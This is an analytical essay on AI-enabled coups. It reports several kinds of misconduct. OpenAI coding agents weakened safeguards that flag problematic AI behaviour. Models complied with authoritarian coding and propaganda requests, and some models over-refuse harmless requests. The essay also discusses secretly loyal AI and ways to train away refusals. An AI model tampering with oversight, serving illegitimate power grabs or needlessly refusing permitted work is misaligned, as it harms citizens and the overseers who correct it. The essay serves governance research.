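The work that people still do may also be the hardest to automate. OpenAI's researchers complained about agents' judgment. They credited people with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but said agents had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI in a headline as saying that "humans are still central to AI development." Hiding a model's loyalty from auditors would take a lot of judgment. A chief executive who was a skilled researcher might supply that judgment personally, while one with a business background would need an accomplice.

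Figures from Anthropic suggest that the balance could change quickly. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to track how much of its AI research is done by AI. Claude led 26 percent of that work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision, so people could still have noticed something odd. The measure also relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

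Outsiders have had trouble checking how much difference this makes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured Anthropic's recent progress on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A company can have good commercial reasons to hide ability, even though ability may in principle be easier to observe than disposition. Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, which would help if they could publish what they found.

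The Hugging Face break-in had already suggested that AI agents would be unreliable help for a coup plotter. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. Such tampering is equally unpredictable, but it might help a plotter avoid notice.

### Governments have gained the most so far

Surveillance is the only one of these technologies whose political effects researchers have measured, and they have mainly studied its effect on protest. OpenAI and Anthropic have measured how much research their AI agents do, but not whether this makes their leaders less dependent on staff. The replacement of soldiers by machines is still almost entirely a projection.

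Surveillance mostly helps people who already hold power, since they control the agencies that run it. Surveillance contracts may also strengthen the government's suppliers. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese AI firms innovated more after winning them. A government can also pressure or exclude a company that refuses its terms, as happened to Anthropic.

Among challengers, the heads of AI companies have gained the most, because they can use the best AI agents before anyone else. Those agents might currently replace about half of the engineers a plot would need, but none of the soldiers. Army officers have gained the least. Partially autonomous weapons give them more firepower, but few successful plotters have lacked firepower, and the weapons do little to win over the rest of the army.

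AI has therefore added little so far to the ability to stage a coup in countries like South Korea. In December 2026, a president who repeated Yoon's attempt might know much more about where each lawmaker was, but would still need people willing to go into the chamber and drag the lawmakers out.

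## Experiments on delegation, obedience and power

If a president could send machines into a parliament instead of soldiers, the machines might obey an order that soldiers would balk at, which would add to the president's ability to stage a coup. The president might also find the order easier to give, which would add to the disposition to try. Researchers can't test this with real coups, but they have tested it with small acts of dishonesty. They have also given people power over others to see how they use it, and asked AI models to help with seizures of power.

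### Cheating at dice through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments, beginning with a task in which lying pays. Participants saw ten die rolls and reported each one, earning as many cents as the number they reported. Anyone who reported ten sixes earned 60 cents, whatever the dice had shown.

In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported die rolls themselves, and the rest had a machine do it. One group gave the machine a rule for each possible roll, such as reporting a 6 whenever the die showed a 2. Another group chose whether the machine would learn from example reports that were honest, partly dishonest or all sixes. A third group turned a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

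| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose examples for the machine | about 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those assigned to a machine could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their honesty was almost the same as in the first study.

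Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes a rule has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial toward profit can leave the machine to work out how to get it. But even the people who wrote rules cheated more than those who reported the rolls themselves, which the researchers hadn't expected. Delegating to a machine may therefore make lying easier even when the person has to specify the lie.

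The 15 percent figure partly reflects the dial's design, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, and moving it even one notch toward profit counted as cheating. However, the main results also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

### People who soften an order

The researchers then asked 390 people to write instructions in plain language, once for a human agent and once for a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and the researchers found no clear sign that people asked for more cheating from machines than from human agents.

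Köbis and colleagues found that GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 98 percent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, and Llama 3.3 followed 79 percent. Human agents followed only about 40 percent, even though they were paid to do as they were told. The gap remained when people received instructions written for machines and vice versa.

A later experiment used taxes instead of dice. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income, knowing that a 35 percent tax on it would go to the Red Cross. When told to declare nothing, machines obeyed 61 percent of the time and human agents 26 percent. Both were equally likely to declare everything, at 35 percent. The remaining 39 percent of human agents declared only part of the income, which the machines rarely did.

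In the tax experiment, people softened the order more than machines did, but they didn't refuse outright more often. Many of the soldiers and police in Seoul did something similar when they went to parliament but wouldn't drag anyone out. Half-hearted obedience is hard for a plotter to foresee. But if a machine either does the whole job or refuses, a plotter has a chance to find out which in a rehearsal.

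Warnings reduced the models' cheating, but general warnings did little to change the newer models' behavior in the dice task. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. It would be little help against a coup plotter, because the plotter would write those instructions.

### The moral cost of giving the order

Greater obedience raises p, the chance of success in the decision rule. The results with the dial suggest that machines could also lower the threshold by easing the burden of giving an order one knows to be wrong, which the rule left out. If a plotter bears this burden, m, whether or not the coup succeeds, the threshold becomes (S + L + m)/(V + L). For the official in the first worked example, an m of 30 gives a threshold of 75 percent. If giving the machine a vague goal cuts m to 10, the threshold falls to 65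 percent.

The Soviet plotters of 1991 seem to have felt this burden, since none of them was willing to take responsibility for a written order to kill civilians. A defense minister could give a machine the goal of securing the parliament building and leave the method open. Leaders can give people vague orders too, but people may ask what they mean. The colonel held up the helicopters over Seoul because nobody would clearly state what the flight was for. If a machine filled in the gaps by itself, the leader would not have to explain the order.

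The experiments give much weaker evidence that people make worse demands of machines than of human agents when they have to put the demand into words. The dice task showed no clear difference between the two. In the tax task, people wanted machines to declare 83 percent of their income and human agents to declare 85 percent, a small but real gap. The form of the instruction mattered far more than whether a machine or a person would carry it out. Military systems that accept broad goals may therefore weaken a commander's restraint more than systems that require each action to be spelled out.

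People may also choose more obedient agents when they can. In another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, participants picked an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. A president choosing among suppliers of military AI would be in a similar position, but with much stronger reasons to want obedience, most of them lawful.

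### Does power make people greedier?

Finer's remarks about mood and the worries of Musk's co-founders at OpenAI both suggest that people may come to want power once it is within reach. Comparing powerful people with everyone else can't show whether power changes people, because greedy people may be better at getting promoted.

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, avoided this problem by assigning power themselves. They recruited people from a Swiss university and randomly made them leaders or followers, according to Government Executive (2014). Leaders decided how much money they and their followers received, and could choose an option that benefited the group or one that paid the leader more but left the group as a whole with less.

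Bendahan and colleagues varied how many followers and how much discretion leaders had. In their first study, with 478 participants, more followers and more discretion each led to more selfish choices. That supports a link from ability to behavior, but it doesn't prove that what the leaders wanted had changed. Leaders can't choose a very selfish option if they don't have one, so adding it may only reveal greed that was already there.

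The second study, with 240 participants, comes closer to answering the question because it followed leaders over time. Leaders who scored higher on honesty made fewer selfish choices at first, but Bendahan and colleagues found that honesty did not protect them from the corrupting effect of power. This fits the idea that power changes people, though leaders may also have learned that nobody would punish them. In the decision rule, that lesson would reduce the expected loss from getting caught without making money or power more attractive.

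Corruption was greatest among leaders who had both a lot of power and high testosterone. That result is more tentative, since showing that two factors reinforce each other takes a larger sample than showing that either matters. If it is right, the same increase in power could affect two leaders very differently.

Random assignment helps identify causes, but it makes the leaders in the experiment unlike real ones. Presidents and company heads have usually sought power and have held a great deal of it for years. Power may already have had its effect on them, in which case obedient machines would change their ability to stage a coup much more than their character. A newcomer who suddenly gained control of powerful AI would be more like the students. In either case, the honesty result is a reason not to rely on sincere promises a leader made before getting the job.

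### What AI companies tell their models to refuse

Developers can try to build into their models some of the reluctance that people feel about following illegal orders. Askell and colleagues justify Anthropic's rule against helping with illegitimate seizures of power by arguing that these have historically needed the cooperation of many people, and that replacing those people with AI could remove an important check. They want Claude to help replace that check by refusing to take part. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes their instruction that Claude refuse even when the request comes from Anthropic.

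One of the document's strictest prohibitions is against helping anyone trying to seize "unprecedented and illegitimate degrees of absolute societal, military, or economic control" (quoted by the University of Oxford, 2026). Yoon's martial law was illegal, but it may not have met this description, because South Korea had lived under generals before and he might not have gained absolute control even if it had worked. A model asked to help with something similar would probably have to rely on the broader rule and its own judgment of what is legitimate.

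OpenAI puts more weight on who is giving the instructions. The October edition of its *Model Spec* (2025) describes a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions and sets red lines, including a ban on using its models to facilitate severe harms such as crimes against humanity. *PowerBench* notes that OpenAI also says its models should not erode participation in civic life. A bloodless self-coup might not violate the ban on severe harms, but it would be hard to reconcile with the rule on civic participation. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), principles that Sam Altman published in April 2026 also oppose concentrating power in a few companies.

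OpenAI does not ask its models to make broader judgments because, it argues, training them to obey only instructions it considered good for society would mean deciding moral questions for a very large number of people. This is a serious objection to Anthropic's approach, since a model trained to judge legitimacy could reject an elected government's lawful orders. But during a constitutional crisis, someone has to decide who is at the top of the chain of command, and a model that left this decision to its operator would be most useful to whoever had seized control of it.

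### How often models refuse

Published rules don't guarantee how a model will behave. Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments. Some scenarios involved requests for help with mass surveillance or disinformation, and others involved abuses by AI companies, such as finding and targeting their critics.

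Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent. But all five models complied almost every time when Hall asked for a routine change to software whose authoritarian purpose was plain from the surrounding code. GPT-5.4, for instance, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for.

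AI judges gave these scores, and Hall had not yet checked them against human judges' scores. The scores also don't measure how well the models would have done the work. Still, the coding result matters because building a loyal army or a surveillance system would consist largely of small programming tasks, and a plotter wouldn't need to tell the model, or most human programmers, what the whole project was for.

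Models have since improved, at least on this test. By July it covered 20 models and 103 scenarios that Hall had kept from developers, according to results reproduced in Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*. Claude Fable 5 resisted 91 percent of the scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol 85 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 12 percent. Hall wrote in his newsletter, Free Systems, that Anthropic had by then begun to use the test in training as well as evaluation. Training on a test can raise scores without improving behavior elsewhere, so Hall wants new scenarios to stay secret.

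*PowerBench* reports much lower refusal rates, but for much milder requests. In one, a recent graduate wants to become the only official who decides the licensing terms of a country's largest research archive, replacing a vote of its contributors. None of the requests mentions illegal means. The 24 models refused 3 percent of requests to gain power without taking it from anyone, 15 percent of requests to reduce someone else's power and 24 percent of requests to take power from someone else. For this last kind, the refusal rate rose from 14 percent when an individual would lose power to 41 percent when a whole society would.

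That pattern is encouraging, since models should be more careful when more people stand to lose. But the same models refused 20 percent of comparison requests that shifted no power, so some of the refusals probably reflect general caution. Average refusal rates for requests that did shift power ranged from 1 percent to 35 percent across models, so anyone free to choose a model can pick one that rarely refuses.

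Seizing power also takes persuasion, and models refuse to help with that less consistently. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade people on extreme topics such as terrorism, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all of them. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and Neudert (2026) tested 17 models on material from real propaganda campaigns by authoritarian states, and most of the models helped at least some of the time.

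A model that refuses to take part in a coup could still help to enforce its results by turning down people who want to get around the usurper's rules. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), models refused about 75 percent of requests for help in getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. They often discussed why a rule might not deserve obedience and then refused anyway. If a general seized power and banned public meetings, such a model might refuse to help citizens get around the ban.

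### From sixty cents to a state

The 40 percent obedience rate in the dice experiment is a poor guide to how many soldiers would obey a coup plotter. The human agents in that experiment gave up a few cents by refusing, and nobody threatened them. Soldiers may face prison or death for disobeying, which makes refusal harder, but obeying may require them to kill, which makes refusal more likely. In the best-known version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s, about two-thirds of participants gave what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to.

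The machines' rate is a poor guide to their behavior in a coup for a different reason. Machine obedience depends on what developers have trained a model to refuse, and the models in the dice experiment all came out before 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both refused every direct request in Hall's test. Developers can clearly make some machines harder to recruit than some people. They can also make machines easier to recruit, and whoever built a singularly loyal system would have deliberately made it obedient.

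The dial result seems more likely to apply outside the laboratory, because it depends on people not wanting to know exactly what they have ordered. Coup leaders have shown the same reluctance. But someone who has already decided to overthrow a government has accepted far more guilt than someone who overstates a die roll. The effect may therefore matter most for undecided people, such as a minister asked to approve a vague emergency plan, and for leaders who move toward a coup in small steps.

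### Whom a company's rules bind

These tests show what an ordinary user can get from a model. Hall points out that they can't show what someone with special access inside a government or AI company could get. He later wrote that the head of a leading AI company, or a powerful official, will always be able to get around a model's safeguards.

Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power, including Anthropic, but Anthropic also writes the rules and trains the model. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes the constitution as a tool for training Claude that does not legally bind the company. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, argue that calling it a constitution risks hiding who has power over the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is too early to make the document hard to amend, because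 Anthropic will need to correct mistakes. He is probably right, but a chief executive could use the same freedom to amend it to remove the rule against seizing power.

The rule can still restrain a company's leaders if they need engineers to remove it, because any engineer could expose the plan. If AI did the engineers' work, the remaining safeguard would be that the model might refuse. The chief executive could try to disguise the change as ordinary programming, the kind of request models handled worst in Hall's March test.

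A government customer may not receive a model that follows the published rules. Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that Anthropic wrote the constitution for its mainline, general-purpose models, so a specialized military version could have different rules. A government could also demand looser terms, as the Pentagon did, or download a model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and train away its few refusals.

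Refusal rules therefore mainly restrain people who have to use the same models as everyone else. A commercial chatbot might refuse to help a colonel plan a coup, but a president who can order a custom system, or a company head who controls the training, can get around the rules.

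## What the answer implies for forecasting AI-enabled seizures

A president who can order a custom AI system may never tell it to empty a parliament, and the attempt may fail even if the order comes. A forecast has to cover both possibilities. Leaving aside the small chance of two attempts in one year,

yearly chance of a seizure = yearly chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

Ability affects both terms on the right, while disposition mostly affects the first.

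### Why ability counts twice

People attempt a coup when their chance of success exceeds their threshold. Better odds therefore lead to more attempts and make each one more likely to succeed. A lower threshold also leads to more attempts but has little effect on their odds of success. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* argues that the likelihood of success strongly affects whether anyone attempts a coup.

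A worked forecast needs a base rate. *Political Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2024), a study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), counts 491 coup attempts between 1950 and September 2023. About 92 percent took place in autocracies, where 53 percent succeeded. That leaves roughly 40 attempts in democracies. Just under half of all attempts succeeded, which implies that fewer than a quarter of those in democracies did. If the world had 50 democracies on average over the period, each faced about a 1 percent chance of an attempt per year. Much of that risk probably fell on poor or new democracies, so let's assume that a rich, established one faces a 0.2 percent chance of an attempt per year, and that an attempt there has a 20 percent chance of success.

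Suppose everyone in such a country who might attempt a coup has a 20 percent chance of success. The chance that one of them will try at those odds is 0.2 percent a year, and it would be 0.8 percent if their chance of success were 40 percent. AI might double the chance of success, make people four times as likely to try at any given odds, or do both.

| What AI changes | Chance of success | Yearly chance of an attempt | Yearly chance of a seizure | Chance of a seizure within ten years |
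|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 0.2% | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| Ability only | 40% | 0.8% | 0.32% | 3.2% |
| Disposition only | 20% | 0.8% | 0.16% | 1.6% |
| Both | 40% | 3.2% | 1.28% | 12.1% |

On its own, the change in ability produces as many coup attempts as the change in disposition, but twice as many successful seizures. Together, the two changes multiply the yearly risk of a seizure by 32. A forecaster who estimated each effect separately and added them would expect that risk to rise by 0.4 percentage points, but it actually rises by more than 1.2.

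The result depends on how many people hold back only because their odds are poor. If everyone willing to try at 40 percent odds would also try at 20 percent, doubling the chance of success would bring no new attempts. The yearly risk would then rise only to 0.08 percent, and the change in disposition would matter more.

Disposition can also affect the second term. A lower threshold for attempting a coup draws in people with worse odds of success, but it may also make recruits easier to find.

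### How well existing models forecast coups

Cebotari and colleagues trained a random forest, a statistical method that averages many decision trees, on 55 characteristics of 192 countries from 1970 to 2019. It uses one year's data to estimate the risk of a coup in the next. They tested it on data from 2020 to 2022. Of the ten countries that had coups in that period, all except Myanmar were among the 25 with the highest estimated risk. The model would rank a randomly chosen case with a coup as riskier than a randomly chosen case without one about 88 percent of the time.

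The model performs well, but it is much better at showing where coups may happen than when. Cebotari and colleagues say it relies more on lasting differences between countries than on temporary shocks. They don't try to predict triggers, such as the reported dismissal of the head of Niger's presidential guard just before the July 2023 coup.

The model is also of little use for distinguishing among rich countries. Its estimate of the risk stops falling once income passes about $2,500 a person, or once older people make up 5 or 6 percent of the population, and almost every rich democracy is far beyond both points. Cebotari and colleagues also find that shocks barely change the risk where institutions and living standards are strong. But the shocks in their data were events like recessions, inflation and unrest, none of which replaced the soldiers whose loyalty helps to keep those countries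 safe. The finding therefore doesn't show that such countries could safely absorb military AI.

Students at the London School of Economics found a similar limit in their project, described in LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, which used data on 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. Their model gave no warning of the assault on the US Capitol in January 2021, when supporters of Donald Trump tried to stop Congress from certifying his defeat, or of the storming of Brazil's government buildings in January 2023. The students say that a model based on conditions such as military influence and type of government can't detect crises that grow out of rhetoric and the erosion of electoral norms.

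A forecaster can be right to give a low probability to something that then happens. But if forty fairly stable democracies each had a 0.2 percent yearly chance of an attempt, we would expect about one attempt every twelve years. The United States, Brazil and South Korea had three violent or illegal challenges to elected institutions in four years. Choosing that period after the events exaggerates the gap. Powell and Thyne's definition might also leave out all three, because crowds carried out two of them and a sitting president the third. The 0.2 percent base rate may therefore describe the kind of coup that rich democracies have least reason to fear.

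Automation could make such models less accurate. The strongest predictor in the students' project was the army's influence over the government, which was more than six times as important as the next predictor. If a president replaced independent-minded generals with obedient machines, that influence would fall, and the estimated risk of a coup might fall too, even though the president's chance of carrying out a self-coup had risen.

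Besides estimating each country's level of risk, the students calculated how far it stood above that country's own average, and this method may transfer better. Haiti's estimated probability in 2024 was only about 0.3, but this was 1.57 standard deviations above its average, and LSE reports that a coup followed within weeks. If risk followed a bell curve, though, about 6 percent of countries, or nine out of 150, would be that far above their average in any year. Still, for a rich democracy, where the level is always low, a change from the country's own past may be the only signal available.

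### Self-coups and seizures by companies

If about 80 percent of self-coups already succeed, as Chin and Wright found, then making every attempt succeed would increase the number of successful self-coups by only a quarter. Any larger increase has to come from more attempts.

The extra attempts could have different causes in different countries. Where courts and parties are weak, presidents may already have good odds, and the number of attempts depends mainly on how many of them want to rule alone. Long-established democracies have few self-coups. Chin and Wright write in Asia Times (reprinted in The African Mirror as *What is a self-coup?*) that when self-coups fail, it is usually because military and party elites defect, and that public support for democracy helps prevent self-coups. AI could replace the soldiers who might defect, but it couldn't replace the president's party as easily.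 Chin and Wright thought it very unusual that Yoon seems to have acted without the support of his party's leaders. Presidents who didn't need the army's cooperation might risk acting without that support more often.

We can infer very little from the fact that no head of an AI company has tried to seize a state. Suppose there have been five leading companies for ten years, or fifty company-years. Even if each company had a 6 percent chance per year of making an attempt, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none. So we can't rule out, from this record alone, a rate thirty times the one we assumed for a whole country. For most of that time, the companies also had nothing like the ability a seizure would need, so the absence of attempts is weak evidence about what their leaders would do with more.

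### The estimates that exist

In his August 2025 AXRP interview, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, a figure he called "very made up". He thinks it fairly likely that a few companies will develop AI far more capable than people, that little will restrain their chief executives, and that the government could take control of the technology if it tried.

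He was less sure about two further steps. Someone has to do something egregious, such as training a secretly loyal system, before the world puts safeguards in place, and the plan then has to work. He gave each roughly a 40 percent chance. Their product is 16 percent, which he treated as in the same rough range as 10 percent. He then wondered whether his estimate should be higher, since a coup could come from either a company or a president. If each posed an independent 10 percent risk, the combined risk would be 19 percent.

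Davidson thinks company heads will quite likely want a little more power than they have. His example is Elon Musk, who he says has altered the instructions of the chatbot Grok so that it promotes political views Musk likes. Attempting a coup is a much bigger step, and the 40 percent estimate has to account for it. A 40 percent chance of an attempt over ten years is about 5 percent a year, or 25 times the base rate in the worked example. That could be right if AI gives people far better odds than past plotters had. But nobody could get such a figure from the historical record, and it combines people's motives with the chance that safeguards arrive too late.

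Davidson also gave no deadline. A 10 percent chance works out to about 2 percent a year over five years, but about half a percent a year over twenty. He did not give separate figures for presidents and companies, and sees considerations on both sides. He adds that an executive coup in China might only entrench the existing system, so forecasters would have to define what counts as a coup there.

In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Hadshar gives no overall figure for the probability and says only that it is "high enough to be very concerning". Her subject is also broader than coups. It covers any way a handful of people could come to make all the important decisions about the future, including through enormous wealth and control over what the public knows. A coup in one country would be neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

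Hadshar's forecast rests mainly on how AI changes the ability to seize power. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, she says that if AI stayed at its present level forever, she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power, only about more moderate kinds. Ambitious people would be just as common in that world, so her worry is about what more advanced AI may allow them to do. She also expects that people willing to seize power would often have other bad traits, but that affects how they would rule rather than how many of them there are.

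*Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible* (2025), a forum post, collected related questions from forecasting platforms, with forecasts as of October 8, 2025. None of the questions was about AI. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25 percent chance that the United States would not be a democracy by 2030, but only a 3 percent chance that Trump would be in power beyond 2028. Most of the 25 percent therefore seems to reflect something other than Trump refusing to leave office, such as gradual erosion of democracy.

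Some of these numbers are also unreliable. A commenter on the post explained why markets tend to overprice unlikely events that are years away. If a market puts an event at 5 percent, someone who thinks the true chance is 1 percent can bet 95 cents to win 5. If the money is tied up for four years, the return is about 1.3 percent a year, which is less than a savings account may pay, so traders have little reason to correct the price. Metaculus doesn't have this problem because its forecasters don't stake money, but its questions can still depend on a definition of democracy that readers wouldn't expect.

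In a footnote, Hadshar mentions a question that is more useful for our purposes, which is whether a G20 country will field a lethal, fully autonomous weapon by 2030. Metaculus forecasters gave this a 30 percent chance. The question is easier to settle because it concerns ability alone. Forecasters could similarly estimate how many people must approve an order to such weapons, or how many companies supply them.

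### What to watch and what to do about it

Someone who thinks ability matters most will watch different things from someone who thinks disposition does, and will want different safeguards.

| What to watch | Can outsiders see it early? | What could be done |
|---|---|---|
| **Ability** | | |
| Who can command automated forces | Often, in laws, budgets and contracts, unless these are secret | Require several people's consent to major orders and train systems to follow the law |
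| How many companies supply them | Usually | Buy from at least two and have their systems check each other |
| How far ahead the best developer is | Partly, because companies can keep their best systems private | Give legislatures and auditors access to comparable AI |
| **Disposition** | | |
| Rivalry between people who could seize power | Partly, though some of it may be for show | Let each side inspect what the other's systems can do |
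| Leaders' risk of prosecution | Yes, but most leaders at risk never attempt a coup | Keep courts independent and make it safe to leave office lawfully |
| Talk of a closing window | Often only shortly before an attempt | Automate slowly and share control before anyone loses power |

The signs of growing ability tend to appear earlier. An army has to write specifications, sign contracts and test equipment before it can deploy robots, which gives a legislature time to object. Davidson points out that an automated army's design will determine whom it supports in a constitutional crisis, even if nobody chose this deliberately. He suggests one possible rule, under which the systems could follow the decision they predict the Supreme Court would make if its judges were acting reasonably and in good faith. That rule would be vague, but people already apply vague legal standards, and a rule of deferring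 to the court's actual decisions would fail if the judges joined the coup.

Having two suppliers could help a great deal. Davidson imagines a military robot that runs on one company's AI and can be shut down by a second company's AI. If each system independently had a 10 percent chance of being secretly disloyal, the chance that both were disloyal would be 1 percent. That chance would rise to nearly 3 percent if 2 of those 10 percentage points came from a cause that affected both systems, such as a spy ring inside both companies. The arrangement also creates a new weakness, since a plotter with access only to the shutdown system could keep the army from defending the government. Shutting down many robots at once should therefore also require several people's approval.

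Companies can apply the same principle internally. Davidson recommends keeping the staff who shape a model's values away from the tests for secret loyalties, so that they can't train the model to pass. He also favors monitoring large uses of computing power. He thinks a carefully designed national AI project could be safer than today's arrangements, in which little restrains companies or presidents, but that several regulated projects would probably be safer still.

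The signs of a stronger disposition are harder to use. Suppose an alarm went off before 80 percent of coup attempts but also in 5 percent of years without one. Even with such an excellent alarm, a base rate of 0.2 percent would mean that only about 3 percent of warnings came before an attempt. A leader's indictment or an angry speech is a much cruder signal. Governments can respond to false alarms about ability with little harm, for instance by requiring a second signature on an order. Treating an innocent leader as a would-be usurper does much more harm and might make that leader feel that waiting is dangerous.

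Measures to reduce the disposition to seize power can also work against one another. A promise of immunity may persuade a president to leave office quietly, but the next president learns from it that breaking the law carries little risk. Inspections that reassure a frightened rival may help an ambitious one find weaknesses in the defenses.

In the worked example, once AI has increased both ability and disposition, reversing the change in ability would cut the yearly risk of a seizure from 1.28 to 0.16 percent, while reversing the change in disposition would cut it only to 0.32 percent. Ability is the better target if the two are equally easy to change. They may not be, because a government can slow the automation of its own army but can't slow a foreign company's research.

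Some safeguards would move the danger instead of reducing it. Hadshar warns that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials. She also warns that publicity about the risk might set off a scramble for power among people who each believe the others are about to act. Forecasts add to that publicity. In the earlier game between two rivals, the tipping point was a one in six chance, so a president who read that a company had a 10 percent chance of staging a coup would be more than halfway there.

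### Can forecasters treat disposition as constant?

The simplest approach is to assume that some people will always want power and to forecast from ability alone. Collier and colleagues take this view of rebellions. With this approach, forecasters don't have to guess what leaders privately want, and governments can add safeguards without first judging anyone's character.

There is also some evidence that ordinary shocks to motives have limited effects. *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters* finds that in autocracies a recession raises the chance of a coup attempt in the following year by 47 percent. That effect is substantial but much smaller than the eightfold increase in seizures that came from doubling the chance of success in the worked example. Some of the recession's effect may also come from the government's weakness rather than from officers' grievances.

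Forecasters can most safely ignore changes in disposition when many people are able to stage a coup. Suppose 200 officers could each do so, and each has a 1 percent chance of being willing. The chance that at least one is willing is 87 percent, and doubling each officer's chance would raise it only to 98 percent. Now suppose AI leaves only three people able to seize power, a president and two company heads. The chance that at least one is willing is about 3 percent, and doubling each person's chance would raise it to about 6 percent. AI would therefore make disposition matter more if it reduced the number of people able to stage a coup.

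AI may also change ability and disposition at the same time. In the worked example, a forecaster who correctly predicted the change in ability but assumed no change in disposition would estimate the yearly risk at 0.32 percent, a quarter of its true level.

Even if disposition were constant, we wouldn't know what it was. Records from rich democracies include a few people who were willing to act on poor odds. We can learn almost nothing from these records about how many leaders would act if they were 90 percent sure of winning, because hardly any have been in that position. That is why the 0.8 percent in the worked example was a guess, and any forecast of the effects of much greater ability needs a similar guess.

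The forecast's time horizon also matters. If the three powerful posts each change hands every five years, 18 people will hold them over three decades. If each person has a 1 percent chance of being willing, the chance that at least one is willing is about 17 percent, whoever holds the posts today. A thirty-year forecast can therefore reasonably start from ability and use an average for disposition. A forecast for the next twelve months concerns three particular people, so it should account for whether one of them is facing prison or has just learned of a rival's plans.
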